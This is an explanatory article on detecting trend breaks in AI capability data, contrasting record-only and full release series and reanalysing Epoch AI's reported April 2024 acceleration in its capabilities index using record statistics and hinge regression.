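# Detecting trend breaks in record-setting data and in all observations

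## Record series, full series and what a break test does

A trend break is a date at which the slope or level of a trend changes. Economists look for breaks in growth rates, climate scientists look for them in temperatures, and people who track AI now look for them in model scores, where a break would mean that progress had sped up or slowed down. The usual method is to fit a regression that lets the trend line bend once, then check whether the bend improves the fit enough to justify including it.

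Many charts of technological progress leave out most systems. They show only those that set a record, such as the fastest computer or best AI model so far. A series of records can only go up, and its slope and any bends depend partly on how many systems people built and how noisy their scores were, as well as on the underlying trend.

A release is one system with a date and a score. Suppose one comes out each month from month 0 to month 5, with scores of 100, 103, 102, 102, 106 and 107. All six releases make up the full series. A record is a release that scores strictly higher than every earlier one. The first release counts as a record because no release precedes it, and the releases in months 1, 4 and 5 are also records. These four records make up the frontier series, which leaves out the two 102s. The running maximum is the best score up to each date. It is 100 in month 0, 103 in months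 1 through 3, 106 in month 4 and 107 in month 5.

Ordinary least squares fits the straight line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope is about 1.26 points a month for the full series and about 1.29 for the frontier series. Analysts sometimes fit the running maximum, filling the months between records either by carrying the last record forward or by drawing a straight line from each record to the next.

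| What the line goes through | Scores, months 0 to 5 | Slope per month | Height of the line at month 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full series | 100, 103, 102, 102, 106, 107 | 1.26 | 103.3 |
| Frontier series | 100, 103, none, none, 106, 107 | 1.29 | 104.0 |
| Running maximum, carried forward | 100, 103, 103, 103, 106, 107 | 1.26 | 103.7 |
| Running maximum, interpolated | 100, 103, 104, 105, 106, 107 | 1.29 | 104.2 |

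The slopes barely differ by chance, because the two 102s fall on either side of the midpoint, where they lower the fitted line but hardly change its slope. If they had come last (100, 103, 106, 107, 102, 102), the fitted slope would be 0.23 a month for the full series and 2.40 for the four records, which end at month 3.

### Fitting a line with a bend

Hinge regression fits two straight lines that meet at an estimated date. The analyst starts with a candidate date τ and fits, by least squares,

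score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero before τ and grows by one for each month after it. So b is the slope before the candidate date, b + c is the slope after it, and the two lines join without a jump. The analyst fits the model at each candidate τ and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes data on AI trends, tried 5,000 candidate dates in the analysis that dated an acceleration to April 2024. It took them all from between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates in the data, assuming that no break falls near the edges.

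For the six releases, the best break date is month 3. The slope is 0.63 before the break and 2.32 after it. Adding the break reduces the sum of squared errors from 7.68 for a single line to 4.60.

That fall proves little, because a line that may bend always fits at least as well as one that may not. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges for the extra freedom. For a least-squares fit of k parameters to n points, with a sum of squared errors SSE, it is (up to a constant)

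BIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + k·ln(n)

and the lower value wins. Epoch AI counts two parameters for the single line (intercept and slope) and four for the hinge (intercept, two slopes and the date). That is arguably a lenient price for the date, since the best of several thousand candidates has more chance to fit noise than an ordinary coefficient does. With six points, the two extra parameters pay for themselves only if the squared error falls by about 45%. Here it falls by 40%, and the single line wins, 5.06 to 5.57.

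The full series suggests a speed-up in month 3, but its four records suggest a slowdown in month 1. The last three records, at months 1, 4 and 5, lie exactly on a line that rises one point a month, so a hinge at month 1 fits all four without error, with a slope of 3 before and 1 after. (A hinge at any earlier date fits equally well, with a steeper first piece.) Neither result is reliable. The hinge has four parameters, so four records leave no data to test it, and BIC falls to minus infinity when the squared error is zero. Real frontier series are longer but still short. Epoch AI's 149 models include 17 records, and with 17 points a 28% reduction in squared error is enough for BIC to prefer the hinge to a straight line.

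This form of BIC also assumes that each point's deviation from the line is random, has the same spread throughout, and is independent of its neighbours' deviations. When neighbouring deviations are positively correlated, a run of points above or below the line looks like a bend, and the n in the formula overstates the evidence. Records violate the assumption by construction, because a release with a lucky high score raises the bar for everything after it, so the error in one record determines which later releases appear in the data. Carrying the running maximum forward day by day makes this worse, because the same score is counted again every day until the next record.

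### What the two AI series measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each AI model, which Epoch AI calculates from the model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers). The method comes from item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. It can compare models that took different tests, though Epoch AI asks for results on at least four benchmarks for models from 2023 or later. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. On Epoch AI's 2026 table, the original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126.2 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162.5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it is not tied to any outside quantity,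 but that this also makes it harder to interpret.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures something narrower and easier to picture. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. Skilled people do most of the software tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length t (for the rest, METR's researchers estimate it). The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve

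P(success) = σ((log h − log t)·β)

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the horizon. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not the time the model spends working on it. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

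GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 4 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released two months earlier, though it corrected a mistake in its fitting that March. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Errors in the horizons are not independent either. Kwa and colleagues explain that an easy draw of tasks makes every model's horizon come out too long. They take this as a reason to trust the slope more than any single point, since an error that all models share moves the whole line up or down. That works if the error hits early and late models alike. It apparently didn't. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling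 time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131. (The two sets of models overlap but are not identical, so the tasks may not account for all of the change.)

Nguyen and Fithian found another way that the measurement scale can make the trend appear to bend. They refitted METR's data with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI, and the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. By their estimate, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. A model family that improved at a steady pace would cross the flat range quickly and then seem to slow down. In METR's older estimates, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of about 30, so the frontier crossed that range during the period in which analysts look for a break. Nguyen and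 Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

### Records only, or every release

Epoch AI and METR have usually fitted trends to the frontier series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes their earlier analyses as keeping, by default, only the models that did strictly better than all previous releases.

One reason to analyze only record-setting systems is that some people want to know when AI systems will be able to carry out a dangerous task, or a month of a programmer's work. The answer depends on the best system available, and the typical release has little bearing on it.

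The full series also includes many small models, which companies release as cheaper versions of the same technology. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder in six sizes on a single day in September 2024, with ECI scores from 87 to 119, when the best model so far scored above 136. Such releases pull down a trend line fitted to all models, even though they don't mean that AI got worse. If the share of small models changes over the years, the trend in the average bends even if the pace of technical progress stays the same.

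METR's time-horizon evaluations also take a lot of work, about a thousand runs and at least one to two weeks each, and METR does not promise to measure every model. When it moved to the larger suite, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, leaving some out because they had been far from the frontier and so were "unlikely to change the estimated trend". That is a fair reason if the goal is to estimate the trend in records, but it means nobody can fit a full series of time horizons, because METR never made all the measurements.

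The dropped releases do carry information, however. GPT-4 held the top ECI score from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus beat it at the end of February 2024. Epoch AI's 2026 table lists more than fifty other releases in between, none of them a record. The frontier series contains only the two records, so it would look the same if only five rivals had tried. But fifty failures are much better evidence than five that the score was hard to beat. The series also leaves out near misses such as GPT-4 Turbo, which came within about 0.2 points of GPT-4, along with much weaker models such as StableLM, a small model that scored 54.

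Small differences can also decide which models are in the frontier series. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, while the 90% interval around each score is more than six points wide. The way models are listed matters too. The scores behind the April 2024 result include a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, at 132.3, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0 a month later is not a record. The 2026 table splits Gemini 1.5 Pro into a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7, which makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet a record. This removes one point from the frontier series and adds another, right next to the proposed break, whereas one redated entry would hardly matter in a full series of well over a hundred models.

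Short series are weak evidence. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their separate trend for 2024 and 2025 because it contained only seven frontier models.

The last objection is that records are selected for high scores, so they over-represent scores that were high by luck, and a line fitted to them does not run through the middle of the full data. This distortion changes with the number of releases, in some conditions enough to make a straight trend look bent. Epoch AI acknowledges part of the problem, noting that more frequent releases can mechanically look like faster progress.

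The 2026 analysis prepared the data in four ways: the frontier series, the running maximum carried forward by day, the running maximum interpolated by day, and a list of "named releases", meaning the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without their minor variants. The broad conclusions held in all four. This is some reassurance, but less than four independent checks would give, because the two daily versions come from the same records as the frontier series. Only the named releases can include models that set no record, and that list leaves out all other developers.

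## Why a running maximum can bend when the underlying trend is straight

If AI developers stopped making progress and kept releasing systems of the same average quality, some a little better and some a little worse, the best score so far would still rise, because every release is another chance to beat it. It would rise quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so an analyst who fitted a hinge to the records would find a slowdown even though average quality had stayed the same.

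Mathematicians have studied records since the 1950s, and others have applied the theory to temperatures, floods and athletics. Their results give the size of this bend and of several others.

### Records without progress

Suppose the scores are independent of each other and all come from the same distribution. Nothing sets the newest of n releases apart from the others, so each is equally likely to be the best, and the record rate (the chance that the newest one sets a record) is

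p_n = 1/n

The expected number of records in n releases is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.577. That is 2.9 records in 10 releases, 5.2 in 100 and 7.5 in 1,000. This holds for any distribution in which ties are impossible.

As Krug explains in *Records in a changing world*, the record events are also independent. If the newest release is the best so far, that gives no information about the order of the older ones, and so none about which of them were records when they came out. The number of records in 100 releases has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so three or seven records would not be unusual.

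How high the records are does depend on the distribution. The algebra is easiest with the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a score below x is

F(x) = exp(−e^(−(x − m)/β))

The location m is where the curve peaks, and the scale β sets its width. The standard deviation is about 1.28β, and the upper tail is longer than the lower one. The best of many draws approximately follows this distribution when high scores become rarer at an exponential rate, so it is a reasonable guess for the score of a release that a developer picked from many attempts.

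If n scores are drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution F with scale β, the chance that all of them fall below x is F(x)^n, which is the same curve shifted up by β ln n. The running maximum therefore rises by an average of about 2.3β between the first release and the tenth, and by the same amount between the tenth and the hundredth. If releases arrive at a steady pace, a chart of the records against the date rises steeply at first and then flattens.

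### More releases and better ones

Olympic records fall much more often than a rate of 1/n would allow. Yang, whose model Krug reviews, tried to explain this by population growth. Suppose N_k athletes compete in period k, and the athletes of every period are equally good on average. The chance that the newest group includes a record-breaker is its share of all the athletes so far:

p_n = N_n / (N_1 + N_2 + … + N_n)

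If the population grows by a factor a each period, the rate of new records settles at (a − 1)/a instead of falling towards zero. If it doubles every period, half of all periods bring a record in the long run. Yang estimated a growth factor of about 1.08 over the four years between Games, which gives a long-run record rate of about 7% of Games in each event. He concluded that population growth was too slow to explain how often records fell.

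Ballerini and Resnick therefore let the athletes improve. In their linear-drift model, release k scores Y_k + δk, where the Y_k are independent draws from one fixed distribution and δ is the drift. The record rate then settles at a value above zero even if the number of competitors stays the same. For most distributions nobody has found a neat formula for it. For the Gumbel distribution there is one, which Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010) give in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*:

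p_n = (1 − e^(−δ/β)) / (1 − e^(−nδ/β))

As δ goes to zero this becomes 1/n. For large n it settles at 1 − e^(−δ/β).

Both models follow from one calculation. In the Gumbel case, the chance that a release from period k scores below x is

exp(−e^(−(x − δk)/β)) = exp(−w_k · e^(−x/β)), with w_k = e^(δk/β)

To get the chance that every release so far scores below x, multiply these terms, which means adding up the weights w_k. With N_k releases in period k, the sum is W = Σ N_k e^(δk/β), and the running maximum has a Gumbel distribution with scale β and location

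β ln W = β ln Σ N_k e^(δk/β)

The chance that a given release is the best so far is its weight divided by W. If all weights equal one, this chance is 1/n for the nth release, and for a group of releases it is Yang's share. If one release arrives per period, the weights form a geometric series and the chance is given by the linear-drift formula.

One release from period k has the same effect on the running maximum as e^(δk/β) releases from period 0, so drift affects records in the same way as growth in the number of releases. For example, Yang's 8% growth per Games in the number of athletes produces as many records in the long run as a constant number of athletes who improve by 0.077β per Games.

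If the number of releases grows by a factor a per period, W eventually grows by a factor a·e^(δ/β) per period, and the running maximum rises by

δ + β ln a

per period. The drift alone sets the slope only when the number of releases is constant.

### A false slowdown at the start

Return to one release at a time, with a small steady drift of 0.1β per release. The location of the running maximum moves from β ln W_(n−1) to β ln W_n when the nth release arrives. Since the new release holds a share p_n of W_n, the expected gain is

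−β ln(1 − p_n)

| Release | Record rate | Expected gain in the running maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 52% | 0.74β |
| 5th | 24% | 0.28β |
| 10th | 15% | 0.16β |
| 20th | 11% | 0.12β |
| 50th | 9.6% | 0.10β |

The underlying trend is a straight line, but the running maximum at first rises more than seven times as fast as it does later. The early releases lift it about 2.35β above what drift alone would give, which is as much as drift adds over 23 releases. Half of that lift comes by the fourth release and four-fifths by the tenth.

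In 50 releases, an analyst should expect about 7.5 records, compared with 4.5 without drift. About five of the 7.5 fall in the first 25 releases. A frontier series therefore has most of its points in the stretch that the start-up effect distorts, and a hinge fitted to them will tend to find a slowdown.

How long the effect lasts in calendar time depends on β/δ, the ratio of the scale to the drift. With a scale of 3 points and a drift of 8 points a year, the ratio is about four and a half months, and the effect has mostly gone after a year. With the same scale and a drift of 1 point a year, it would last several years.

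The start here is the date the dataset begins, which may be long after people began building such systems. The first few releases on any chart have little to beat. An analyst who cuts off the early years creates the same problem at a later date unless they carry the old best score over into the new series.

### A false speed-up when releases multiply

Suppose the drift is 8 points a year, the scale is 3 points, and the field has been going long enough for the start-up effect to have faded.

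| Yearly growth in the number of releases | Slope of the running maximum, points a year |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0 |
| Doubling | 10.1 |
| Quadrupling | 12.2 |
| Tenfold | 14.9 |

The typical release improves by 8 points a year in every row. To get a slope of 15 from a drift of 8, release numbers would have to grow roughly tenfold every year, so even fast growth in releases would not turn 8 into 15 at this scale. A larger scale makes the effect proportionally larger. At 6 points, a doubling adds 4.2 points a year instead of 2.1. (Falling numbers work the other way. If releases halve every year, the slope drops to 5.9.)

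A change in the growth rate of releases quickly bends the running maximum. Suppose the number of releases is steady until some date and then quadruples every year. The expected slope of the running maximum rises from 8 to 11.4 within six months and to 12.0 within a year. On a chart with a few records a year, that looks like a break at the date when the growth began.

Even a single doubling of the release rate makes the running maximum steeper for a while. If the rate then stays at its new level, the running maximum gains about 5.7 points over the next six months instead of 4, and about 10 points over the first year instead of 8. After that, the slope returns to 8 points per year, but the line stays β ln 2, or 2.1 points, higher than it would have been. If the doubling happens near the end of the data, the analyst sees the steeper stretch but not the return to the old slope.

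The records alone cannot separate these cases. The best score in period k has a Gumbel distribution with location δk + β ln N_k, so a drift of 8 points with releases quadrupling each period gives period bests with exactly the same distribution as a drift of 12.2 points with a constant number of releases. To tell them apart, an analyst needs either the number of releases, which the frontier series leaves out, or a comparison that holds the number of draws fixed.

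Whether the faster slope is an error depends on the question. If the differences between releases are real, more attempts do produce a better best system, so a forecast of the best system's abilities should use the slope of 12.2. The number of releases can't keep quadrupling for long, though, since five years of it would turn 50 releases a year into more than 50,000. Once the growth stops, the slope falls back to 8. The slope of 12.2 doesn't show that developers have found better methods, because the average release improves no faster than before.

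### Records favour lucky scores

So far β has stood for real differences between releases, but scoring error can have the same effect. Suppose every release sits exactly on a trend of 8 points a year, and the 3-point scale comes entirely from scoring error. By the same arithmetic, if the number of releases quadruples every year, the measured frontier climbs 12.2 points a year while the best system improves by only 8.

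If the release rate and the noise stay constant, so does the gap between the frontier and the trend. At 80 releases a year the gap is about 12 points, but a line that is 12 points too high everywhere still has the right slope. The slope can be wrong when the noise changes. Suppose the benchmark is improved and the scale of the scoring error falls from 3 points to 1. New releases would now push the frontier only about 3 points above the trend, but the old lucky record is still 12 points above where the trend was. At 8 points a year, the trend needs a little over a year to close that difference, and there are few records in the meantime. The better measurement therefore makes the chart show a stall and then a recovery.

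Krug analyses a distribution that doesn't drift but whose width grows as a power of the number of releases, n. In a fixed distribution, the number of records grows like ln n. If the distribution widens, the number of records grows like (ln n)² for normal or exponential distributions and like the square root of n for a uniform one. If a uniform distribution narrows, records stop after a finite number.

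*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the top score on real leaderboards tends to overstate the model's ability. The paper calls this error the winner's curse, auction theory's term for the highest bidder's tendency to have overestimated the prize. A benchmark score is an average over a limited set of tasks, so it depends partly on which tasks the designers happened to include, and the top model is likely to be one that those tasks suited.

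To estimate the correction, they draw a random subset of the tasks with replacement, rank the models again on that subset, and record how far the new winner's score on the subset exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They repeat this thousands of times, average the results, and rescale the average to the size of the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks on which they compared 173 entries, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.90 percentage points. Across 14 benchmarks, the excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest value on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

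The method was tested by splitting each benchmark in half, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The correction reduced the average difference between the winner's scores on the two halves from 2.38 points to 0.73, so about a third of the error remained. The method corrects only for the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark, not for variation between runs of the same model or any advantage developers gain by tuning their systems to the test.

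The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those rises were smaller than 0.90 points, the error for the leaders in early 2026, which is only a rough guide to the error in earlier records. An error of that size hardly changes the slope of a line that climbs many points a year, but it can change which releases count as records and when records are set.

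The same reasoning applies to the ECI. Epoch AI's 90% intervals imply a standard error of at least 1.8 points. If ten equally good models had independent errors of that size, the top score would be about 2.8 points too high on average. Errors that all the models share would cancel out in the ranking, so the true figure is probably smaller.

The excess also depends on the design of the benchmark. Xu and colleagues show that it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. If the field moves from large, easy benchmarks to small, hard ones, the top scores become more inflated, and the frontier looks steeper than it is.

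### Private testing

All of this assumes that the analyst can count the tries. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that outsiders could not do this for Chatbot Arena, a prominent leaderboard. Visitors to the site type a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers use the votes to estimate a score for each model on a scale like chess ratings. The researchers combined several sources covering about two million of these comparisons and 243 models.

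They found that some developers tested several versions of a model on the site under false names and then published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 from Meta on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private versions from academic labs. (Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the same leaderboard, and they say so.)

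Publishing the best of several scores raises the expected score even if the versions are identical. In one test of this, two copies of the same model, submitted under different names, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in internal tests scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is within each score's margin of error of about 20 points either way. LMArena, the organisation behind the site, made this point in its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. But a developer who can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one still benefits from such a gap.

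The two sides disagree much more about how large the advantage becomes with many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported two different results. The gain is about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text of their paper. If the versions' scores follow a normal distribution, these gains imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, so they can't both come from the same simulation settings. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily and that the spread alone determines the result. LMArena's own simulation, which starts from real Arena data and uses identical versions, gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

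A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for identical versions. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, the standard error of a score is about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good models would score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. LMArena adds that the error fades as new votes come in after the release, which is true of the Arena because it collects votes continuously. The error remains in a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks, or in a chart that keeps each model's score from its release date, because neither adds new evidence.

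LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the versions a developer tests usually differ in real quality. Picking the best one therefore gives users a better model, and helping people find the best model is what a leaderboard is for. The note argues that only the part of the gain that comes from scoring error is a bias.

Unreported testing can make it harder to date a break in a leaderboard's trend. A developer who tests 27 versions and releases one has made 27 draws, but the dataset shows only one. If the real differences between versions have a scale of 1 point, the best of 27 is on average 3.3 points better than a typical one. If developers doubled the number of versions they tested each year, the frontier would rise by an extra 0.7 points a year while the number of releases stayed the same. An analyst who corrected for the number of published releases would miss this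 effect completely.

Private testing may also affect the timing of records. Singh and colleagues note that in November 2024 a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model took it on the 20th, and another Google model took it back on the 21st. They consider it unlikely that a company could lead twice in a week without testing several versions at once, though this is only an inference from the dates. A chart of records would show three steps in eight days, which could reflect the timing of announcements as much as progress.

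### Other spreads

The results above assume that scores follow a Gumbel distribution, and real scores may not. The upper tail matters most, because the release-rate effect depends on how quickly scores thin out near the top. The ECI scores of 2023 and 2024 are spread far more widely than a scale of 3 points would suggest, but nearly all of that spread comes from small models that had no chance of setting a record.

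The table shows how much the expected best score rises when the number of equally good releases doubles. All four distributions have a standard deviation of 3.85 points, the same as a Gumbel distribution with a scale of 3. The heavy-tailed example is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³.

| Spread | From 10 to 20 releases | From 20 to 40 | From 40 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
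| Uniform (bounded) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Normal | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Gumbel | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Pareto (heavy-tailed) | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

With a bounded spread, extra releases soon stop helping because the best score is already close to the limit. With a normal spread, each doubling of the number of releases raises the best score by less than the one before. With a heavy tail, each doubling raises it by more, so the frontier curves upwards when releases grow at a constant percentage rate, even if the drift doesn't change. That growth adds a constant amount to the slope only if the distribution has an exponential upper tail, as the Gumbel does. If AI scores are closer to normal, the slopes of 10.1 and 12.2 are too high, and the release-rate effect explains even less of a large acceleration.

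The effect of drift on the record rate also depends on the spread. For small drift, Franke and colleagues found that the rate at the nth release is 1/n plus the drift times a coefficient. The coefficient grows in proportion to n for a uniform spread, and slowly for a normal one, from 0.77 per standard deviation at the 10th release to 1.12 at the 50th. It is constant for an exponential spread and shrinks as n grows for a heavy-tailed one. In general, a given drift affects the record rate more when the distribution is narrow than when it is broad. Their formulas hold only when the drift is small or large compared with the spread. They found no general method for the range in between, where a fast-moving technology might well fall.

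A heavy tail also makes the start-up effect last longer. With a drift per release of 0.01 times the scale, the record rate takes on the order of 10 releases to settle for a uniform distribution, 100 for a Gumbel, and 10,000 for a Pareto whose tail falls as 1/x². With a tail that heavy, the start-up effect would not fade within any realistic dataset.

The drift model has been tested on weather records. *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (Wergen, Hense and Krug, 2012) cites an earlier finding that the average European weather station had 17 record-high days a year between 1976 and 2005, 5 of which the model attributed to warming. Without warming, the 30th year of a series should bring 365/30, or about 12. So the model predicts well how often records occur. It did less well at predicting how high the records were. It fitted the summer months, but in winter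 the lopsided distribution of daily temperatures hid the warming trend. This matters for AI charts because a hinge regression uses the heights of the records as well as their dates.

For most distributions, drift also makes record events depend on one another. The events are independent when there is no drift, and for the Gumbel distribution they stay independent at any drift. They are also independent in Yang's model, where the number of releases grows but their quality doesn't. Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011), in *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables*, measured the dependence by comparing how often two successive releases both set records with how often they would if the events were independent.

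For uniform and normal distributions, a record is less likely right after another record than it would be if records were independent. The first record has raised the value to beat, and the steady drift has had no time to catch up, so records come at more regular intervals than independent events would. For heavy-tailed distributions, a record is more likely right after another. In one simulation with a Pareto distribution, pairs of consecutive records came about three times as often as independence would predict.

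One explanation is that a single extraordinary score can stand for a very long time. A new record suggests that no such score is in the way, so more records are likely to follow. Records therefore come in clusters with long gaps between them, even though the trend is straight and releases arrive at a steady rate. An analyst who fits a hinge to such a series can easily find a speed-up where a cluster begins or a slowdown where one ends. All these results assume that releases are independent draws, which is doubtful when a company publishes six sizes of one model on the same day.

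## A break test on records: the April 2024 acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that, and concluded that the pace of progress had nearly doubled. It tested for the break with a hinge regression on records, so the start-up effect, a changing release rate and lucky scores could all have affected the result. Epoch AI also published the date and score of every model, so anyone can repeat the fit and see which records it depends on.

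### The published test

The standard ECI leaves out models released before 2023 because few of them have scores on enough benchmarks. For this analysis, Epoch AI included older models with at least three scores, which took the series back to December 2021. It stopped there because only two models from 2019 and 2020 would have qualified. The resulting dataset has 149 models, 17 of which set a record. In its announcement, Epoch AI urged caution about the scores from before 2023.

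Of the 5,000 candidate dates, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared error. The slope is 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. Epoch AI compared the hinge with a straight line using BIC and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which works the same way but has a penalty of 2 per parameter instead of ln(n).

| Fit to the 17 records | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
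| One straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Hinge, break on 8 April 2024 | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The hinge does better on both. Epoch AI converts the gap in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the records are roughly 5.7 times as probable under a trend that bends as under one that doesn't. This counts the search over 5,000 dates as one parameter. Counting it as two would reduce the gap to about 0.65 and the Bayes factor to 1.4.

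To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI used the bootstrap. This method draws a new dataset of the same size at random from the old one, with replacement, so that some models appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst repeats the whole analysis on each new dataset and looks at how much the answers vary. The middle 90% of the answers were:

| Estimate | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
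| Slope before the break, points a year | 6 | 11 |
| Slope after the break, points a year | 13 | 18 |
| Speed-up (ratio of the slopes) | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

Epoch AI also drew 2,000 resamples from just the 17 records. The hinge had a better AIC than the straight line in 90% of these samples and a better BIC in about 80%.

The interval for the break date spans 17 months and ends before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI says only that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models.

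It also found a similar break in METR's time horizons, a 40% speed-up in October 2024, but this may not be independent support. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that developers and benchmarks influence each other, so both series could share measurement error.

### Rebuilding the 17 records

The following list contains only the releases in Epoch AI's table that scored higher than every earlier release. A hinge fitted to these points reproduces the published slopes and AIC and BIC values.

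| Date | Record | ECI | Width of the 90% interval | Distance from the hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Dec 2021 | Gopher | 104.0 | 27.2 | −5.9 |
| 13 Dec 2021 | GLaM | 109.0 | 27.1 | −1.0 |
| 28 Jan 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 110.0 | 33.3 | −1.1 |
| 15 Mar 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | 17.9 | +6.5 |
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 18.1 | +5.3 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | 12.7 | −1.9 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 | 12.8 | −2.2 |
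| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.3 | 12.8 | −2.5 |
| 24 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | 8.8 | +1.0 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 | 7.2 | +0.4 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 3.9 | +2.2 |
| 9 Apr 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.0 | 5.2 | −0.9 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 146.8 | 5.0 | +1.6 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 148.8 | 6.8 | +1.2 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed by definition | 0.0 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 4.5 | −2.2 |
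| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 6.8 | −0.3 |

Only six records come before the break. Four fall within 14 weeks, between December 2021 and March 2022, and only one falls in 2023. So the slope of 8.3 comes from a line through a cluster of old models at one end and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus at the other.

The frontier climbed unevenly in that period, not at a steady 8 points a year. It rose 21.8 points in the 15 months from Gopher to GPT-4, and a least-squares line through those five records has a slope of 14.6 points a year. In the next 11 and a half months it rose 0.8 points. From Claude 3 Opus onwards the slope is 16.0 points a year. The records therefore show a fast climb, a pause of almost a year and another fast climb. The hinge averages the first climb and the pause into one slow stretch.

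Other curves fit the same 17 points about as well or better:

| Fit | Parameters | Squared error | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 237 | 50.4 |
| Quadratic curve | 3 | 180 | 48.6 |
| One bend, on 8 April 2024 | 4 | 138 | 47.0 |
| Two bends, at GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 6 | 87 | 44.8 |

The quadratic accelerates steadily, with no break, and its BIC is within 1.6 of the hinge's. Epoch AI acknowledged that it did not compare the hinge with smooth acceleration in this analysis. The fit with two bends has the lowest BIC, but that doesn't establish that there were two breaks, because it has six parameters for 17 points and its first piece relies on the least certain scores in the table. Still, its first and last slopes are nearly equal, which makes it hard to say that progress was slow before April 2024 and fast afterwards.

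The start-up effect probably accounts for some of the early climb. Gopher is a record only because the dataset begins with it, and the next few releases had little to beat. If this effect made the 2022 climb steeper, the true slope before the break was lower than 8.3, and the speed-up Epoch AI found was larger than it appears.

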